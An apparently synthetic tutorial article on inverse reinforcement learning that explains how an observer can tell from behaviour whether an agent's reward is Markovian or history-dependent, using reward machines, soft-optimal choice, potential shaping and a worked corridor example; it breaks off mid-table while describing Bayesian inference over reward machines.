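# Inferring from behaviour whether an agent's reward depends on the current state or on history

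## Rewards that depend on the present and rewards that depend on the past

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. An observer records what the agent does, assumes that it acts to collect reward, and searches for a reward function that would explain its actions. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Most methods also assume that the reward at any moment depends only on the agent's current state and action.

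Many goals break that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee when someone has asked for it. If the robot's representation of the current state leaves out the request, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often requests come and how large the penalty is for making a cup. An observer could therefore explain an unfamiliar agent's behaviour by a reward for the state it is in or by a reward for what happened on the way there.

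### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

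A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each situation. If those probabilities depend only on the current state, the policy is memoryless and is usually written π(a | s). A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the agent takes the recorded action and the probability that the environment then moves to the recorded next state.

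The agent aims for a high return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards along the trajectory. Discounting by γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

A reward is Markovian if the current state, action and next state determine it. It is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, if earlier states or actions also matter. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, illustrate the difference with a treasure hunt. An agent that finds a map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and then visits a certain jeweller receives a reward of 35 there. If the agent has already sold the map to a rival jeweller, the same visit earns nothing, even though the agent is in the same cell.

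An agent with a Markovian reward doesn't need memory, because some memoryless policy does as well as any policy that uses history. If the reward depends on history, even the best memoryless policy may do poorly, as with the coffee robot.

### Fitting a reward to behaviour

People were trying to infer objectives from behaviour before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of the cost function behind them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave one of the earliest treatments in machine learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two motives in Ng and Russell's work, which are to model how humans and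 animals learn and to obtain a reward that an engineer can use to train an agent to behave well in some domain. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting what an agent will do after its environment changes requires its actual reward, since a reward that merely reproduces the old behaviour may not predict the new behaviour.

To fit a reward, the observer needs a model of choice that links reward to action. An agent that always takes the best action is the obvious candidate and a bad one. A single slip has probability zero under that model, so one slip in a thousand steps would rule out every reward except those that make the slip optimal too. IRL therefore often assumes a soft-optimal policy, which is the unique policy that maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is zero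 when the agent always does the same thing in a state and highest when it chooses evenly among its actions. The resulting policy has the form

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

where b runs over the actions available in s. This is the soft-optimal choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s: the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value V(s′) of the next state. The value of a state is in turn V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum over actions. Each quantity refers to the other, so a computer starts from a guess and updates both until the numbers settle.

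The parameter λ is the temperature. As λ falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one, and as λ rises, the probabilities of all actions become more equal. Every action keeps a positive probability. With two actions, a and b, the odds of a over b are exp((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/λ), so they depend on the two values only through their difference.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use a similar rule. It has the same exponential, with α in place of 1/λ, but their Q is the ordinary optimal value, which assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next step on. The two rules can give different probabilities for the same reward, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

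With a choice rule in hand, IRL becomes a problem of maximum likelihood: find the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum. Some of its terms are log π(a | s), which depend on the reward. The rest describe the starting state and the environment's moves, which do not, and so they drop out of the search. Gleave and Toyer set out the procedure for a reward made of weighted features:

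1. Start from any weights and compute the soft-optimal policy for them.
2. Work out how much of each feature that policy would collect on average, and how much the recorded agent collected.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that the agent collected more of than the model does, and lower the weight where the agent collected less.
4. Repeat until the two agree.

### Reward machines

Histories grow without limit, so a reward that could depend on them in any way would have infinitely many free parameters, which no finite record could determine. Fitting a history-dependent reward therefore requires giving it a finite memory. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) does this with a reward machine, a finite automaton that takes events from the environment as input and gives rewards according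 to its current node. Each node is a state of the machine's memory, not of the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent patrols four locations, A, B, C and D, in that order. The machine's four nodes record how far the agent has got in the round, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching D only if the agent has already passed through A, B and C.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a version that pays by node and event, which they call a simple reward machine. Leaving out terminal nodes, it has four parts:

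- a finite set of nodes U
- a starting node u₀
- a function δ(u, ℓ) that fixes the next node
- a function ρ(u, ℓ) that fixes the reward

A labelling function L assigns each state of the environment a label ℓ, which is the event or property that the machine reads. When the agent moves from s to s′, the machine in node u reads ℓ = L(s′), outputs the reward ρ(u, ℓ) and moves to node δ(u, ℓ).

A reward machine with a single node has no memory, but it can represent any Markovian reward. Adding nodes lets the machine track more history, but it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. These include sequences, loops and conditions, but not unbounded counting. For example, no reward machine can reward an agent for visiting one place exactly as often as another when runs can be any length.

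To find out how an agent would behave under such a reward, one combines the machine with the environment. The product MDP has as its states the pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node. Its transition probabilities are

p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and its reward for that step is ρ(u, L(s′)). The environment moves as before, and the node follows along deterministically. In the product the reward depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markovian, and all the methods for ordinary MDPs apply, including the soft-optimal choice rule with (s, u) in place of s. Rens and Raskin state the equivalence as a proposition: any strategy has the same expected value in the original environment with the machine as it has in the product. It follows that an agent can act optimally on the machine's reward while remembering nothing about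 the past except the current node.

The observer also has to record behaviour differently when the reward depends on history. For a Markovian reward, an unordered collection of state–action pairs is enough, because the probability of each action depends only on the state in which the agent took it. Topper and colleagues had to attach to each pair the sequence of labels that came before it, so that they could work out which node any proposed machine would have been in when the agent acted.

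### An agent that alternates

A corridor has three cells: Left, Middle and Right. The agent starts at Left. From either end it can only step to Middle, so it has a choice only at Middle. It receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the end opposite the one it last visited, and 0 for every other step.

Two nodes, "last end was Left" and "last end was Right", are enough for this reward. The labels are the names of the cells. In "last end was Left", the label Right gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the other node, while Left and Middle give no reward and leave the machine where it is. "Last end was Right" works the same way with Left and Right swapped. The machine starts in "last end was Left" because the agent starts at Left. If the agent started at Right, the machine would start in the other node.

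Three cells and two nodes make six pairs, but two of them never occur, because an agent standing at an end has just made that end the last one visited. The product MDP reduces to this:

| Cell | Last end | Move | Reward | Next cell | Last end after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | to Middle (no choice) | 0 | Middle | Left |
| Middle | Left | right | 1 | Right | Right |
| Middle | Left | left | 0 | Left | Left |
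| Middle | Right | left | 1 | Left | Left |
| Middle | Right | right | 0 | Right | Right |
| Right | Right | to Middle (no choice) | 0 | Middle | Right |

Swapping left and right throughout leaves the table unchanged, so the two ends have the same value, E. An agent at Middle that last visited Left gets 1 + γE by going right and γE by going left. These values differ by 1 for any discount factor γ and any E. By symmetry, the same holds when the agent last visited Right.

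The odds of alternating are therefore exp(1/λ) to 1. At a temperature of λ = 1/ln 19, about 0.34, the odds are 19 to 1, so the agent alternates 95% of the time. At λ = 1 it would alternate 73% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.99%. The choice rule of Topper and colleagues gives the same 95% with α = ln 19, since the gap between the ordinary optimal values is also 1. This agreement depends on the symmetry of the example.

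An agent whose only reward is for alternating still sometimes fails to alternate because it also gets a bonus for randomness. Both choices lead to ends of equal value, so the same calculation applies to every visit to Middle. Constant alternation earns a reward of 1 per visit and no bonus. Alternating 95% of the time earns 0.95 in reward and about 0.067 in bonus, a slightly larger total, while a coin toss earns only about 0.74 altogether. When the model describes a real agent, the bonus is a way to represent mistakes, making them more likely the less reward they lose.

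The corridor also illustrates how to fit a reward. Suppose the observer records 100 choices at Middle, 95 of them alternations, and knows the machine but not the size w of its reward. With λ fixed at 1, the model predicts 50 alternations at w = 0, which is too few, so the procedure raises w. The prediction rises to 73 at w = 1 and 88 at w = 2, then reaches 95 at w = ln 19, about 2.94, where the search stops. The fitted reward is nearly three times the true one, but the policy is identical because choices in this model depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature.

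### The same reward over a larger state

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the observer defines the state. Over the three cells alone, the reward in the table above is history-dependent. If the observer instead defines the state as the cell together with the last end visited, the table is an ordinary MDP with four states and the same reward is Markovian, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

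The policy also looks different depending on whether the observer takes history into account. Cao and colleagues note that an observer can estimate a memoryless policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Over a long record, the alternating agent goes left from Middle half the time and right half the time, as if it were tossing a coin. When the observer sorts the visits to Middle by which end the agent visited last, the agent goes right 95% of the time after Left and left 95% of the time after Right.

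Adding history to the state is an old technique in planning. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They noted that a rich enough state space can always encode such rewards but is hard to design by hand. They wrote the rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the goal holds now and somebody requested it one step ago", and gave an algorithm that builds an equivalent MDP.

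In a sequel, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove set out two requirements for the added variables. Together with the existing state, these variables must determine the reward, and their present values must be enough to update them at the next step. "Last end visited" meets both requirements. "Cell occupied two steps ago" determines the reward, since an agent that arrives at Right is rewarded exactly when it was at Left two steps earlier, but it does not meet the second requirement. An agent at Middle was at Middle two steps ago whichever end it has just left, so the observer would also have to record the previous cell to update the variable.

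*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* claims that such an enlargement always exists outside pathological cases. If the state contained the entire history, every reward would be Markovian and the distinction would disappear. Enlarging the state can also help predict what the agent will observe. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues describe an agent that sees only the room it is in, while a cookie is in one of two other rooms. The probability that the agent finds the cookie in the next room it enters depends on what it saw and did earlier, as well as on what it sees now. Once the node of a suitable reward machine is added to the current view, the rest of the past does not affect that probability.

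A claim that an agent's reward depends on history is therefore incomplete without a description of the state. For the corridor, the states are the three cells unless stated otherwise.

### The question for an observer

The question is whether an observer who has only trajectories and a fixed description of the state can tell if the agent acts on a reward that is Markovian over that description or on one that depends on the past. The trajectories do not include the rewards or the nodes of any reward machine. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) poses the inference problem with both hidden. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also removes the labels, so the observer must infer everything about the agent's memory from the sequence of environment states.

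In the corridor, a soft-optimal agent with a Markovian reward over the three cells has the same probability of going right at Middle wherever it has just come from, so no such reward makes it alternate 95% of the time. The two-node machine could explain the alternation, but the behaviour doesn't establish that it is the agent's reward. Other rewards may be policy-equivalent to it, meaning that they produce the same observable policy in the same environment. The corridor may also contain a hidden state, a fact that affects the agent but is missing from the observer's description. For example, if a feeder at each end refilled only when the agent visited the opposite end, an agent with a plain reward for food would alternate too.

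## What behaviour can reveal about a reward in principle

Suppose the observer has an endless record in which the agent visits every state again and again, so the observer can find the exact policy and transition probabilities by counting. Suppose the observer also knows the discount factor γ, the temperature λ, and that the agent's policy is soft-optimal for some reward. Recording more of the same behaviour would not resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

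### The rewards behind a soft-optimal policy

The value V(s) is λ times the logarithm of the denominator in the soft-optimal choice rule, so the rule has a shorter form, π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, the reward must satisfy

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

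where E averages over the states s′ that can follow action a in state s.

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and Cao and colleagues proved that the policy does not constrain V at all. Any choice of a number V(s) for each state defines a reward r through the formula. For this reward, r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + V(s), which is a candidate for Q(s, a). Substituting this into the right side of V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ) gives V(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b | s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. The equations for Q and V have only one solution, so the chosen V is the true value function for this reward, and the choice rule gives the observed policy.

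Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one V(s) per state. In the corridor, the reward has four numbers, one for each pair of cell and move. A memoryless policy there has one adjustable probability, that of going right at Middle, which leaves three free numbers, one per cell.

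Economists reached this result first. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar proved a version for dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person always takes the best option but each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the person sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates their theorem and shows that, when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the model gives exactly the soft-optimal choice probabilities with λ = 1. We therefore can't tell from a record of choices whether an agent's randomness comes from hidden shocks or from a bonus for randomness.

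Economists usually get a single answer by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. The policy then determines the remaining rewards. In a model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller takes as given. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation because it doesn't rule out any pattern of choice. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the method returns a different reward function that also explains the observed behaviour but may mispredict what the agent will do if the environment changes.

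### Potential shaping and behaviour that never occurs

Suppose two rewards from the family have value functions V₁ and V₂, and let Φ = V₂ − V₁. The rewards then differ by γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping, with Φ as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every MDP. Along a trajectory, the discounted added rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. In their sum, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so shifts the return of every policy equally.

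With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 at Right and 0 elsewhere, the corridor agent would receive 0.9 each time it entered Right and −1 each time it left. The penalty on the next step, discounted by 0.9, exactly cancels the bonus, so the two together give the agent no reason to visit Right, although the bonus alone might suggest one.

For a soft-optimal policy in a fixed environment, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in a reward on states and actions, provided the agent can reach every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for runs of fixed length, where states and actions may be continuous: two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus any change to the reward for behaviour that has probability zero. A soft-optimal agent takes every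 action with some probability, so in a finite environment such behaviour occurs only in states that no sequence of actions can reach. In the corridor's product MDP, the agent is never at Left while the machine's node is "last end was Right", so the reward for that pair can be any number without affecting behaviour.

The formula uses the logarithm of each action's probability, which can be hard to estimate from a real record. An action with a probability of 0.1%, for example, will probably not appear in a hundred visits to a state.

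Rewards that also depend on the next state are even more ambiguous. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward. If a move leads to either of two cells equally often, a reward of 1 in one cell and 0 in the other has the same effect as ½ in both. Transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump from Left to Right, can have any reward. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one reward into the other.

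How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any reward that yields the right behaviour is enough for imitating an agent, but understanding the agent's motives requires the reward itself. They work out the ambiguity for three models of choice: optimality, the soft-optimal rule, and a rule that applies the soft-optimal rule's exponential to ordinary optimal values.

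The same authors ask when an observer can assume the wrong model of choice and still infer a reward of the right kind, for instance one that ranks all policies correctly. They conclude that, for each reward, the agent's true rule must produce the behaviour that the assumed rule would produce for some equivalent reward. In the corridor example, an observer who assumed λ = 1 when the true temperature was about 0.34 inferred a reward nearly three times the true one, but scaling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the inferred reward still ranked them correctly.

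However, Skalse and Abate's theorem holds only if the observed behaviour is possible under the assumed model. No Markovian reward over the three cells makes an agent alternate 95% of the time, so the theorem does not apply to a Markovian reward fitted to the alternating agent. The best such fit matches the long-run frequencies, half left and half right. A reward of zero everywhere achieves that, as though the agent did not care where it went.

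### Histories in place of states

Let h stand for everything up to the present: the states and actions so far, ending in the current state s. Histories can themselves serve as the states of an MDP. When the agent takes action a after history h, the next history h′ is h with a and the new state s′ added, and its probability is p(s′ | s, a). The derivation above goes through unchanged and gives

r(h, a) = λ log π(a | h) + V(h) − γ E[V(h′)]

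for any bounded function V of the history.

The simplest choice is V = 0, which leaves r(h, a) = λ log π(a | h). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward of this form myopic, because the future is worth nothing whatever the agent does and it can choose well without looking ahead. The policy is soft-optimal for this reward. If the agent used probabilities q(a) after some history, its expected reward plus bonus for that step would be λ Σ q(a) log π(a | h) − λ Σ q(a) log q(a), which is never positive and is zero only if q matches π. Any policy that departs from the recorded one therefore does worse.

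The construction works for any policy that keeps every action's probability above some positive floor. With occasional slips, an agent might alternate, repeat a fixed sequence, or go right at Middle on prime-numbered visits and left on the rest. Each of these behaviours is exactly soft-optimal under some history-dependent reward. **An unrestricted history-dependent reward can therefore explain any such behaviour**, so we learn nothing about the agent from finding one that fits.

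For the alternating agent with λ = 1/ln 19, the log-policy reward is λ ln 0.95, or about −0.017, for alternating and λ ln 0.05, or about −1.017, for going back. The original reward was 1 for alternating and 0 for going back. Both rewards are exactly 1 higher for alternating, and a potential that depends only on the cell turns one into the other.

Among policies that give every action some chance, a policy is soft-optimal for some Markovian reward on states and actions exactly when it is memoryless. If the policy π is memoryless, λ log π(a | s) is a Markovian reward that makes it soft-optimal. Conversely, a Markovian reward gives values Q(s, a) that depend only on the current state and action, and the soft-optimal policy computed from them is unique and memoryless.

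This holds for runs that never end. In a run of known length, even an agent with a Markovian reward may change its behaviour as the end approaches, so the number of steps left has to be part of the state.

If we know the policy perfectly, we can compare the two kinds of reward without fitting either. We only need to check whether the agent's actions depend on history once the state is given, that is, whether π(a | h) differs between histories h that end in the same state s. The alternating agent's choices at Middle depend on history, which is enough to reject every Markovian reward over the three cells.

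### Rewards on states or labels alone

The equivalence with memoryless policies relies on letting the reward depend on the action. Many methods assume that it depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, and any preference between them has to come from where they lead. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if a single function V satisfies

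λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = γ (E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b.

In the corridor this is one equation, for the choice at Middle, and a suitable V always exists. But none exists for an agent that, in each of two rooms, X and Y, switches rooms 80% of the time and stays otherwise. At λ = 1, its behaviour in X requires γ(V(Y) − V(X)) = ln 4 and its behaviour in Y requires γ(V(X) − V(Y)) = ln 4, which can't both be true. The agent's policy is memoryless and a reward for switching explains it, but no reward for being in a particular room does.

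The same problem arises with reward machines. If a machine's only input is the label of the room just entered, a one-node machine must give the same reward for entering Y whether the agent came from X or was already in Y. A two-node machine that records the previous room can reward switching and fit the behaviour perfectly. An observer who compared only these two models would conclude that the agent's reward needs memory, even though its actions don't depend on history. The one-node model failed because its reward couldn't depend on the action. A fair comparison therefore either lets the Markovian reward depend on the action and the states before and after it, or first checks that some reward on states alone could have produced a memoryless policy.

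History-dependent rewards can also explain less behaviour when they depend only on the sequence of states, not on actions. If each action leads for certain to a different next state, the sequence of states reveals every action, and the log-policy reward still works. But if two actions always lead to the same state, no such reward can explain why an agent prefers one of them.

Coarse labels restrict reward machines further. Suppose the machine in the corridor receives only the label "end" or "middle", which does not distinguish Left from Right. Every trajectory then produces the same sequence of labels, so every policy earns the same reward from any such machine, and the soft-optimal agent goes Left or Right from Middle with equal probability. No such machine can therefore explain the alternating agent, however many nodes it has.

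Even when a reward on states can explain the behaviour, it may not be the only one that does. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The corridor violates them because the agent is always at Middle on one step and at an end on the next. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward for being at Middle and subtracting 1 from the reward for being at either end doesn't change the behaviour, because the loss of 1 comes a step after the gain and is discounted to 0.9, which cancels it. Cao and colleagues also show that observing the agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can remove ambiguity of this kind.

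### Constant rewards and potentials over histories

The test of memorylessness depends on the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal. If the observer assumes only that the agent's behaviour is optimal, meaning that it earns the highest expected return, then no behaviour can rule out a Markovian reward. This is because every policy earns the same return from a constant reward, so every policy is optimal for it. Cao and colleagues mention this as a pathological case that makes the inference problem ill-posed. For example, a reward of zero in every cell is Markovian, and an agent that always alternates is optimal for it. So is an agent that follows any other rule, however much of the history that rule depends on.

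Excluding constant rewards would not help much, because other Markovian rewards can also make different behaviours equally good. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching either end is Markovian and not constant, but the agent earns the same whichever way it goes, so always alternating is still optimal.

An observer could require that the recorded policy be the only optimal one. No Markovian reward would then explain constant alternation, because some memoryless policy always does as well. But no Markovian reward would explain a memoryless coin toss either, since always going left would do just as well. Ng and Russell's early method was less strict, choosing the reward that most clearly separates the recorded policy from its alternatives. Soft-optimality avoids ties because each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy. For a constant reward in the corridor, that policy is the coin toss,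 so 95% alternation is evidence against a constant reward.

Potential shaping works for histories as well as for states, which creates another ambiguity even for soft-optimal agents. For any bounded function Φ of the history, adding γ E[Φ(h′)] − Φ(h) to a reward leaves the policy unchanged, but it can make the reward depend on the past when the original did not.

Consider an agent in the corridor that chooses at random at Middle. A reward of zero explains it. Now let Φ be 1 when the agent has just arrived at the end opposite the one it last visited, and 0 at all other times, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward for a step is 0.9 times the potential after the step minus the potential before it:

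| Step | What happened | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to Middle | start of the run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to Right | alternated | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right to Middle | left the end | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle to Right | went back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to Middle | left the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to Left | alternated | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Left to Middle | left the end | 1 | 0 | −1 |

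This reward gives a bonus for alternating, much as the original two-node machine does. It is history-dependent, since the same move from Middle to Right earns 0.9 in one row and nothing in another. But each bonus brings a penalty of 1 on the next step, which is worth −0.9 at the moment of choice. Alternating and going back are therefore equally good, and the soft-optimal agent chooses between them with equal probability at every temperature. The bonus and penalty cancel only if the run continues long enough for the penalty to apply. If the run stopped when the agent reached either end, the agent would keep the last bonus without the penalty, so it would tend to alternate on its final move.

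A memoryless policy therefore shows only that some Markovian reward is policy-equivalent to the agent's reward, which by the formula for histories means that the two differ only by shaping with a potential over histories. The agent's reward may still depend on history. Actions that depend on history given the state are stronger evidence, because if the agent is soft-optimal, its reward cannot be Markovian over that state description, and shaping cannot make it Markovian. History-dependent rewards can also differ from each other only by shaping, so different reward machines can be policy-equivalent.

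### Tasks that Markovian rewards cannot express

Researchers have separately studied which tasks a designer can set by giving an agent a Markovian reward. Some tasks cannot be set this way, but an observer may not be able to use these results to recognise a history-dependent reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They let the task take one of three forms:

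- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies from better to worse
- an ordering of trajectories

For each form they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward works.

One of their counterexamples has two states with two actions in each. Alice accepts the two policies that take a different action in each state and rejects the two that take the same action in both. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because one acceptable policy takes action 1 there and the other takes action 2. Any policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal, so the rejected policies are optimal too. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason, since a reward that made all four directions optimal would also allow the agent to change direction at every step.

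*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) states that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. Under plain optimality, therefore, no Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

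Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had none, and the share with a reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Some inexpressible sets become expressible if the acceptable policies need only beat the rejected ones, rather than be exactly optimal. Suppose Alice, with the same two states, rejects only the policy that takes action 2 in both. Any reward that makes the other three policies exactly optimal makes the rejected one optimal too. If they need only beat it, a slightly lower reward for action 2 in each state is enough.

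Adding components to the reward or information to the state can also make more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the idea that maximising a sum of rewards can represent any goal, and notes that one of the counterexamples can be resolved by simply constructing a richer state. The task becomes expressible once the state contains what the task depends on, just as the corridor task does once the state includes the last end visited.

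None of this helps an observer who watches one agent follow one policy. Suppose Bob has learned Alice's task and takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. A reward of 1 for those two state-action pairs and 0 for the others makes this the only optimal policy. If Bob slips occasionally, the log-policy reward fits instead. Either way, a Markovian reward explains everything Bob does. No Markovian reward could express Alice's task because she approves equally of the opposite policy and disapproves of the other two, but the observer cannot learn either fact from Bob's trajectories. That would require evidence about policies Bob does not follow, such as the behaviour of many agents with the same task or Bob's own rankings of alternatives.

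The rock, paper and scissors example stops being an obstacle for a different reason. It depends on plain optimality, whereas a soft-optimal player with a constant reward chooses each of the three with equal probability, and every other policy does worse.

The alternating agent is not an example of these results either. Abel and colleagues consider only memoryless, deterministic policies, so their setting excludes a policy that alternates over three cells. In the corridor, the observer can see that a single policy depends on history, and this dependence rules out a Markovian reward.

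### Every behaviour maximises some utility over histories

A similar idea to the log-policy reward appears in a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning they will look as if they maximise expected utility. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that we learn almost nothing from this, because any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function.

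For any policy, Shah defines a utility U(h, a) that is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent following the policy collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can collect more. This works for both a chess program and a robot that only twitches. Shah concludes that one can't infer that a system pursues goals merely from its maximising some utility.

The log-policy reward applies the same idea to agents that choose at random, and it is slightly more robust. If the agent's actions can end the run, Shah's utility may give it a reason to depart from the policy once, to prolong the run and collect more 1s later. One fix is to give no reward after the first departure. The log-policy reward doesn't need a fix because the future is always worth zero.

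*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) responds to Shah, broadly agreeing but treating the issue as more complex than Shah does. Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

For the inference problem, the most useful reply is that the argument works only if utility functions may depend on every detail of the past. If they are restricted, the claim that an agent maximises one of them can be false. For example, a utility function that depends only on the state of the world can't reward each action for being the one the policy prescribes. Shah accepted that such restrictions give the claim content but wanted a reason to believe that the agent satisfies them. An observer who fits a reward machine needs the same kind of reason, because giving the machine a small memory is an assumption about the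 agent.

The corridor shows how much restricting the reward narrows the range of behaviour it can fit. Before its tenth choice at Middle, an agent may have any of 512 histories, and there are 1,023 possible histories across the first ten choices. An unrestricted reward can fit a separate probability of going right after each history. A Markovian reward has to use one probability for all of them, and a machine with the nodes "last end was Left" and "last end was Right" can use two.

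Two probabilities are enough for the alternating agent but not for one that visits each end twice before changing over (Right, Right, Left, Left and so on). After visiting Right, this second agent returns to Right if the end it visited before that was Left, and goes to Left if it was Right. No other two-node machine can produce this pattern either. One node would have to stand for "go right" and the other for "go left". Starting from "go right", the machine reads Right and then Middle, and those two labels always take it to the same node. It could therefore repeat the move for ever or change over every time, but it could not repeat the move once and then change.

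## Searching for the reward machine that best explains an agent

A two-node machine for the corridor consists of two tables, one giving the next node and one giving the reward. With three labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 64 ways to fill in each table, so there are 4,096 possible machines. There are far more machines with more nodes, and fitting one to an agent's behaviour means searching among them.

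Topper and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference. They give every reward machine R a prior probability P(R), update it on the recorded behaviour D to get a posterior probability P(R | D), and look for the machine with the highest posterior.

### Scoring one machine

The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and the label of every state. Each entry in the record holds a state sᵢ, the action aᵢ that the agent took there, and the sequence of labels up to that moment. Scoring a candidate machine takes four steps:

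1. Run each label sequence through the machine to get its node uᵢ at that moment.
2. Combine the machine with the environment into a product MDP and compute the optimal value Q(s, u, a) of every action there.
3. Convert the values into action probabilities and multiply them over the whole record.
4. Multiply the result by the machine's prior probability.

In symbols,

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π_i [ exp(αQ(sᵢ, uᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(sᵢ, uᵢ, b)) ]

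where b runs over the available actions and a higher α means fewer mistakes.

Each candidate groups the same record differently. A one-node machine pools all the visits to Middle, while a machine that tracks which end the agent visited last splits them into two groups.

The prior favours machines in which most labels pay nothing and leave the node unchanged. It is proportional to a product with one factor for every entry in the machine's two tables. For a machine with n nodes and G possible reward values, the factors are:

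| Table entry | Factor |
|---|---|
| Reward of zero | p_r |
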